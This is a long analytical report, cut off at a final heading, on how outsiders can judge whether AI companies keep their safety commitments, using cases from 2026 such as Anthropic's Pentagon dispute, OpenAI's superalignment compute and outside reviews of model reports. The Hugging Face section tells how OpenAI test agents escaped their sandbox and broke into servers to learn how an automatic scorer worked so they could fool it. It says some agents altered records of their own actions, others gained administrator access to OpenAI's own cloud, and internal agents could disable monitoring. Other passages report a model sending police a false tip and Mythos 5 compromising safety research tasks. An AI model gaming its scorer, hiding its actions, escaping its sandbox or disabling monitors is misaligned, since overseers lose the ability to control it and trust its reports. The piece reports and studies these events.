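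But a surge in downloads after the refusal doesn't show that Anthropic expected one, and replacing billions of dollars in business contracts would take a great many subscriptions. Anthropic had also defended the same two restrictions in private. Amodei and a senior Pentagon official began exchanging emails about them in early December, weeks before the press covered the dispute, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that mainly wanted attention had little reason to do that.

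Anthropic described the damage differently to customers and to the courts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected, while the company told the courts that it could lose billions. The two claims are compatible, because Amodei was describing the Pentagon's fairly narrow formal letter and the company was telling the courts what it could lose if Hegseth's wider ban stood. But a company has reason to play down losses to customers and stress them to a judge, so neither statement is a neutral estimate of what the refusal cost.

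The courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

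### How narrow the refusal was

Anthropic had already worked with the military. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In his statement of 5 March, Amodei wrote that the company was proud to have supported operational planning and cyber operations. He called the disputed restrictions "two narrow exceptions" and offered the military Anthropic's models at nominal cost until it could replace them.

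The United States was at war with Iran at the time. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) cites a source who said the military was using Claude in its operations there. Journalists later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded he did not know how the military had used the system, but said this use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

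That answer is consistent with what Anthropic had promised. Its weapons restriction covered weapons that act without a human decision, so it didn't apply when Claude helped a person choose a target, however quickly that person approved the suggestion. Its surveillance restriction protected only Americans. People who took the refusal as a general stand against harmful military use had assumed a much broader commitment than the one Anthropic defended.

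Anthropic also could not tell whether the military was respecting the two limits, which existed only in the contract. According to the court, Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and cannot change or shut down a model once the military has it. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was less about what the military would do than about whether a supplier may set limits beyond those in the law. Anthropic's refusal shows that it would accept heavy losses to keep two clauses in a contract, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would respond to a use the clauses didn't mention.

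### Holding back Mythos

*The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release broadly. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks that exploited them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers obtained similar models.

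No published rule clearly required this decision. Anthropic had removed a passage on hacking from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The decision is therefore evidence of how the company behaves without a specific commitment, but little evidence of whether it keeps the commitments it makes.

By not selling Mythos to everyone in April, Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from general sales until 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards in Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model. The timing fits a safety motive, since the general release came with extra safeguards. But Anthropic may have given up less than nine weeks of sales. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and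 the government might have stopped general sales of Mythos too.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to advertise the model. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic had not invented the danger, though a company can have a good reason for caution and also benefit from the publicity.

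A restricted release also helped Anthropic with the government that had just banned its products. The company briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos outside the company, and on 17 April Amodei discussed working together on it at the White House. According to news reports from around that time, cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or feared lawsuits after a serious attack. Public documents don't show how much any of these motives mattered.

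### A lower hacking score at Moonshot

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, accepted a weaker product to limit misuse. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five sixths of the possible improvement.

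In November Moonshot published the model's weights, so anyone can now run it on their own computers. A developer cannot monitor these users or filter their requests, so the choice of training data is one of the few precautions that still work after publication. A skilled user could train the missing knowledge into a copy, but Moonshot cannot take the precaution back for this model, which makes it a sunk cost in Quek's terms.

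Moonshot wasn't among the twelve companies whose published safety frameworks METR compared, so it was not keeping a promise made in one. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments. Most customers who want help with programming also lose little if a model is worse at attacks. On 3 December, its model led all models with public weights on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders can check the 81% by testing the published model. The 90.5% is harder to confirm because they don't have the version that achieved it, so they have to rely on Moonshot's report to judge how much performance it gave up.

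### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the team 20% of the computing power "we've secured to date". Advanced chips were scarce, so any chip this team used was unavailable for serving customers or training the next product.

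OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. The report relied on about half a dozen unnamed people.

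OpenAI's best defence is that its promise of computing power covered four years and had no schedule. Some of Fortune's sources were unsure whether the company meant to provide equal amounts each year or a little at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI also said that other teams would continue the work. But if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the computing power later, it would have needed to keep a team that could use it or announce who would receive it instead.

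The promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and therefore owed the team 20. Once it had 1,000 units, the same 20 would be 2% of the total. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI still fell short. Although the promise gave a precise percentage, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it, because the company didn't publish how much computing power it had or how much the team received.

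### Calls for regulation and positions on actual bills

A company risks almost nothing by asking for regulation in general, but supporting a particular bill can hurt its business, because the bill might pass. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, commission outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI later also opposed SB 53, which required much less.

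A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a bill because it thinks the bill is badly written. That explanation is more convincing when the company proposes an alternative and then supports it. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which made the stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

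Anthropic's record on bills is better, but its positions have not always required sacrifices. The company asked for changes to SB 1047, and legislators adopted several of them. One stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, mostly required practices it already followed. Support for a bill can also be weak evidence of a company's own safety work. Elon Musk backed SB 1047, and the institute later gave his company xAI an F.

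In 2026 Anthropic began to ask for much stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described political institutions as very slow. By November he wanted Congress to consider giving the government authority to block training or releases. Such a law would burden Anthropic far more than SB 53. But a company risks little by endorsing a strict law that is unlikely to pass, so Anthropic's position will be more informative once Congress has a bill to vote on.

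### Promising to slow down if others do

By early summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most capable models, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that every such call depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. No company promised to go first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

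The calls became more urgent in September. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an incident he thought could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever its competitors did, but the other two require agreement among companies or governments.

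Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay or its direction the same day. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Congress had still passed no law by 30 November, when AI leaders made another round of appeals, which VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact.

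A promise that depends on rivals costs little to make because its condition may never be met. Suppose slowing down would cost Halden, the invented developer, $1 billion, and there is a 2% chance of an agreement that triggers its promise. The expected cost is then $20 million. Halden gets the goodwill immediately, and an uncommitted developer would find making the same promise just as attractive.

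Yet a committed developer might have good reasons not to promise more. The table gives invented values for Halden when it and one rival each decide whether to slow down. The values include both profit and the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halden slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Halden races | 2 | 1 |

Halden does best by slowing down if its rival does too. If the rival races, Halden loses business by slowing down and the world is hardly safer. Halden should therefore slow down only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A promise to slow down if the rival does would accurately reflect its interests.

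Suppose instead that Halden cares less about safety and would get 4, not 2, from racing while its rival slows down. It would then race whatever the rival did. But it would still make the same conditional promise, because the promise might persuade the rival to slow down. Outsiders cannot tell from the promise which version of Halden made it. Inspections would help by revealing a breach early, and a law with large enough penalties would make racing unattractive even to this version. Amodei similarly argues in his November essay that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies.

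Foreign competition limits what such a law could achieve. In September Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects. If that lead is short, or if China would not join an agreement, the conditional promises would probably change very little.

Anthropic took one further step without waiting for competitors. VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Since a new model earns good margins for only a few months, six weeks could be expensive. But the delay became public through Amodei's own essay. Many employees also reportedly believed that the company's strongest models were already too dangerous to release, and delaying the successor to a model that a company cannot sell costs less than delaying a product that customers are waiting for.

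### Restraint as marketing or regulatory strategy

Critics of the September essay focused on who was asking for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown could keep the leading company ahead, and that company would also look responsible to investors and customers while it waited for others to agree.

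David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Sacks argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that large developers can absorb but small ones cannot. A $10 million assessment would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Berkowitz suggested that companies may also hope that volunteering limits will help them avoid a harsher crackdown, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal to make the most advanced AI illegal.

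The argument about fixed costs is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, such as SB 53, which has a revenue threshold. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify, so exempting them is risky. Some of Amodei's proposals would also hurt the leading companies most. Letting a government block the training of the most capable models, for example, would mainly affect the companies that train them.

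A proposal can be good even if it benefits its author. Noah (2026) treats these as separate issues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supporting regulation but not letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. This addresses the worry about regulatory capture better than arguing over whether Amodei is sincere, which outsiders can't settle.

In September, Sacks proposed a test of sincerity when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A sincere company might fail this test by refusing to slow down alone, for the reasons in the table, but passing it is still informative. Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial pass. OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do. The postponement may have cost OpenAI's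 owners money, but a company can also postpone a share sale because its finances or the market are unfavourable, and it can keep developing models at full speed while it waits.

### What a record adds to a single act

Each of these acts has a believable explanation other than concern for safety. Anthropic could have refused the Pentagon for publicity, restricted Mythos to repair its relations with the government, and delayed training because its computers weren't ready. A sceptic who uses a different explanation each time has to assume a series of coincidences. In the earlier example of delayed releases, one delay raised an observer's confidence from 50% to 67%. Three independent acts, each equally strong evidence, would raise it from 50% to 89%.

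A company's sacrifices aren't independent evidence if one explanation covers them all. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so restraint may be part of its brand, in which case a second or third well-publicised sacrifice adds little. Sacrifices are better evidence if the company made them in private, or if they cost more than a good reputation could plausibly earn back. One example is the weeks of private emails before the Pentagon dispute became public, the contents of which came out through a lawsuit.

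A long record of restraint creates much stronger expectations than a single refusal, and those expectations can change what a company does next. Customers and employees who chose Anthropic for its restraint would have more reason to leave if it stopped, so each expensive act of restraint gives the company more to lose by abandoning the policy.

Anthropic's revised policy, which dropped the pause commitment, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Within a week, the company withdrew one promise because keeping it had become too burdensome, and accepted the risk of losing billions of dollars to keep another. An observer who saw only one of these decisions would have badly mispredicted the other.

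## Evidence from employees, leaks and legal action

Anthropic and its competitors announced most of their sacrifices themselves. Employees, leaks and legal action can show what a company did when it did not expect outsiders to find out. Someone other than the company, often a worried employee or a lawyer trying to win a case, selected this evidence.

### What silence meant at OpenAI

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and could be worth millions of dollars. Altman said he had not known about this threat and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents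 allowing OpenAI to take back equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

Until then, outsiders could have taken some reassurance from how few former employees complained. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 20 of them saw it break a safety promise. If half of those 20 speak up, 10 of the 90 who stay silent (11%) saw a breach. If the threat of losing their equity leaves only one willing to speak, 19 of the 99 who stay silent (19%) saw one. A person's silence should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that they saw a breach from 20% to 11% in the first case, but only to 19% in the second. Because OpenAI kept the agreement secret, outsiders did not know which case applied.

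Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Someone with only mild doubts about the company would be unlikely to give up that much money, so his refusal is good evidence that he was seriously worried, though much weaker evidence that he was right.

California's SB 53 now prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious risks and report a danger to officials or to their managers. The law does not cover reports to journalists or outside assessors, so the public may still not learn of the danger.

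### Warnings from current and departing staff

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number of OpenAI employees among them at 394, about a third of the total.

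Many of the letter's signatories had seen unreleased models, and those with shares in their employers could lose money from a slowdown. But signing with a thousand colleagues carries little personal risk, and within two months the companies' leaders were also calling for a slowdown. The letter shows that concern was widespread among staff, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular company kept a particular promise.

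Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon's main charge was that both companies cared more about winning than about safety. An insider is well placed to form that opinion, but outsiders can't check it the way they could check a claim that a company skipped a test.

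Axios published a more specific account on 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

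"Many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and readers cannot question unnamed sources. Anthropic's pause on general releases six days later supports part of the report, because a company would be unlikely to take that step if its staff had no serious doubts. The pause does not confirm what Axios reported about OpenAI, or how badly the models had behaved in tests.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

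Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

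The researchers responded with a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI and with their own posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

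Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also deny leaking information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, and say the resulting article undermined their work.

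These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues do not deny that Korbak and Balesni shared material with outsiders or that Wang opened the email, but they dispute that any of this went beyond their jobs or the norms of the time. They write that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI calls the policies clear. The written rules from that period, together with the messages, would probably settle much of the dispute, but neither side has published them. Both sides also have an interest in how they are seen, since dismissed employees want to appear principled and their former employer wants to appear fair. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished real misconduct or suddenly enforced a rule it had previously let people break.

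Whichever account is right, other employees saw OpenAI remove METR's main contact without a public explanation, so they have reason to be more careful about what they tell METR. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence that all is well than it was in September. OpenAI could repair some of the damage by publishing clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, as the three requested.

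### What outsiders missed before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products because they would have hidden the models' full abilities. Hundreds of AI agents running on these models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

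The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. In its first statement after the attack, OpenAI (2026) still described the test environment as "highly isolated". The company published a 37-page technical report five weeks later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describe what the report added.

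| Date in 2026 | Event | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks | Hugging Face's notice, 16 July; OpenAI's statement, 21 July |
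| 19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own systems and gain administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August |

OpenAI's July statement was misleadingly incomplete. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which readers could easily take to mean that its monitoring had worked. But OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked and four days after Hugging Face made it public. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

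None of the usual outside checks had predicted the incident. The Future of Life Institute's summer index, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. An OpenAI team had already seen agents going online without permission by that date, but the institute had no access to that information. The public record contained one clue, a statement in OpenAI's February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that the company monitored internal use only after the fact. A careful reader could have inferred that OpenAI might be slow to notice an escape, but not that an escape was likely.

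The public first learned of the attack from its victim. According to The Record, Hugging Face disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face had its own records, which OpenAI did not control. A less capable victim might not have noticed the attack, leaving OpenAI to decide when, and perhaps whether, to tell the public.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also corrected part of OpenAI's explanation. In July OpenAI had said that the agents were after the answers to the test. The outside researchers studied about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some also altered records of their own actions. This account is more worrying than OpenAI's because it involves concealment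 as well as cheating. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the missed warnings in May and June or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

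The suit is based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It is separate from the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53 by omitting risk tiers from its system cards. A deception claim can concern anything a company told the public, so it might cover voluntary promises that the company left out of its legal safety framework. If the claim succeeds, other developers will have more reason either to keep such promises or to stop making them.

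The most striking new claim in the California Attorney General's complaint is that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI probably did give the state a figure of that size, because it could easily expose a false account of its own admission. The description "lost control" is less certain, since it could cover anything from an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page to an attack on another company. The number also means little without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

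The state also complains that OpenAI withheld the details that would clear this up. California served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and shared information. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI sent only what it was comfortable sending. The court can check by comparing the requests with the answers, but people outside the case cannot.

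Pusateri also said that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the incident. The first point has some support, since Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed by late August that their models had hacked real systems during testing. But the deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's own statements were true, and other companies' failures don't affect that.

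California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase that lets plaintiffs assert things they have not yet proved. Its lawyers also chose the facts and wording that help their case. On 22 November Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, no court was publicly known to have ruled on the allegations.

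### Federal demands and a suit against five developers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

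A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC's motives are open to question because another part of the federal government was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's terms, but no public evidence connects that dispute to the FTC's investigation, which also covers OpenAI. The documents could be valuable whatever the motive, though the public may see few of them unless the agency brings a case.

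In November four campaign groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups argue that the companies are developing systems they cannot control and that the companies must be stopped. They cite press reports that OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government health database, and that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

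The groups' complaint adds little new evidence about conduct because it relies heavily on news coverage and the companies' own warnings. If the case survives the companies' first objections, the groups can ask for internal documents and question employees under oath, which could produce new evidence. Their use of the warnings is less convincing. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but that is a forecast for the whole world and does not show that Anthropic broke a promise.

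In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. US law penalises companies that mislead investors, which makes a prospectus more reliable than a blog post in some respects. But companies also list every danger they can think of, to protect themselves from lawsuits. A specific fact in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, is much more informative than a general warning.

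### Why OpenAI and Anthropic attract most of the evidence

Nearly all the insiders who have spoken out worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies recruited people who worry about catastrophic risks, and such people are more likely to object when safeguards weaken. Employees who see nothing wrong have no reason to resign in public or call a journalist, so warnings overrepresent the views of the most worried. A company with few worried employees may produce no warnings, so the lack of similar warnings from xAI or DeepSeek is no sign that those companies are more careful.

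Legal scrutiny is uneven too. After OpenAI's agents attacked a company that went public about it, state officials responded quickly. On 3 August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. Each demand may reveal more about OpenAI, while a developer with equally poor controls but no well-known victim discloses nothing.

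Incident counts are especially unreliable for comparing companies. Suppose two developers each had 100 escapes. One searches all its records carefully and finds 80, while the other checks a tenth of its records and finds eight. The careful company looks ten times worse. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 may partly reflect how thoroughly it searched after July.

A developer's disclosures can also be used against it in legal action. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Courts need such evidence, and a company should not escape responsibility by confessing. But a competitor's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to search the company's records for such incidents at all. Requiring every developer to look for these incidents and report them under one definition would weaken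 that incentive. California's current reporting rule is too narrow to do this, as it did not cover even the attack on Hugging Face.

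## Assessors with access inside the companies

METR and Redwood Research could correct OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had given them internal records, though only for one week. Companies decide what outside assessors can see and publish, which limits what the assessors and the public can learn. Some assessors see only published documents. Others can test a model, read a private version of a company's report, or work inside the company with nearly as much access as an employee.

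### What readers of a system card can check

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, used only published documents to compare Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some of the headline results depend on Anthropic's own testing software and methods, on large computing budgets, or on model settings that customers can't use. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't run the models because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export order.

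A result that nobody can repeat may still be correct. Simula found similar practices across the industry, but Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, when a model has seen test answers during training.

Simula's researchers still found problems by reading the card carefully. It included a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had placed this finding beneath a reassuring headline, which the researchers called the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They also criticised a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Simula could judge how Anthropic presented the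 sevenfold increase but not whether the figure was right, and it knew about the increase only because the institute had tested the model and Anthropic had published the result.

### Ten days with a model

An assessor who can run a model can test it directly instead of relying only on reported scores. Before deploying Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, with the model's written reasoning visible. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it used a few tests of research ability, including an open-ended research task and a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

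These tests only supplemented the main evidence, most of which came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft summary before METR signed off on the final text. Someone who read only that METR had evaluated the model would probably overestimate how much METR itself had measured.

Testing one model also doesn't show how a company's staff use it or whether anyone is watching when it misbehaves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that tried to cover these questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about how they controlled AI agents. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR wrote that they had no editorial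 control over the public report.

### Reviewing a company's argument

METR has also reviewed the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found in May that the survey provided little information because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

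METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there were no public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Because Anthropic was expected to revise the report, METR published a second review that anticipated the changes, but advised readers to use the first. That advice was sound, since the public would learn less from a review of the corrected text about how carefully Anthropic had originally argued.

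In October METR reviewed a different part of the next risk report, on whether models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developer never intended. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it already knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely.

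Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from its claims, but they couldn't check whether Anthropic's monitoring of internal use worked as the company described.

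Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but a right of veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and vetoes three of those four. The public sees seven reviews, one of them critical, so assessors seem to find serious fault 14% of the time instead of 40%.

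### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

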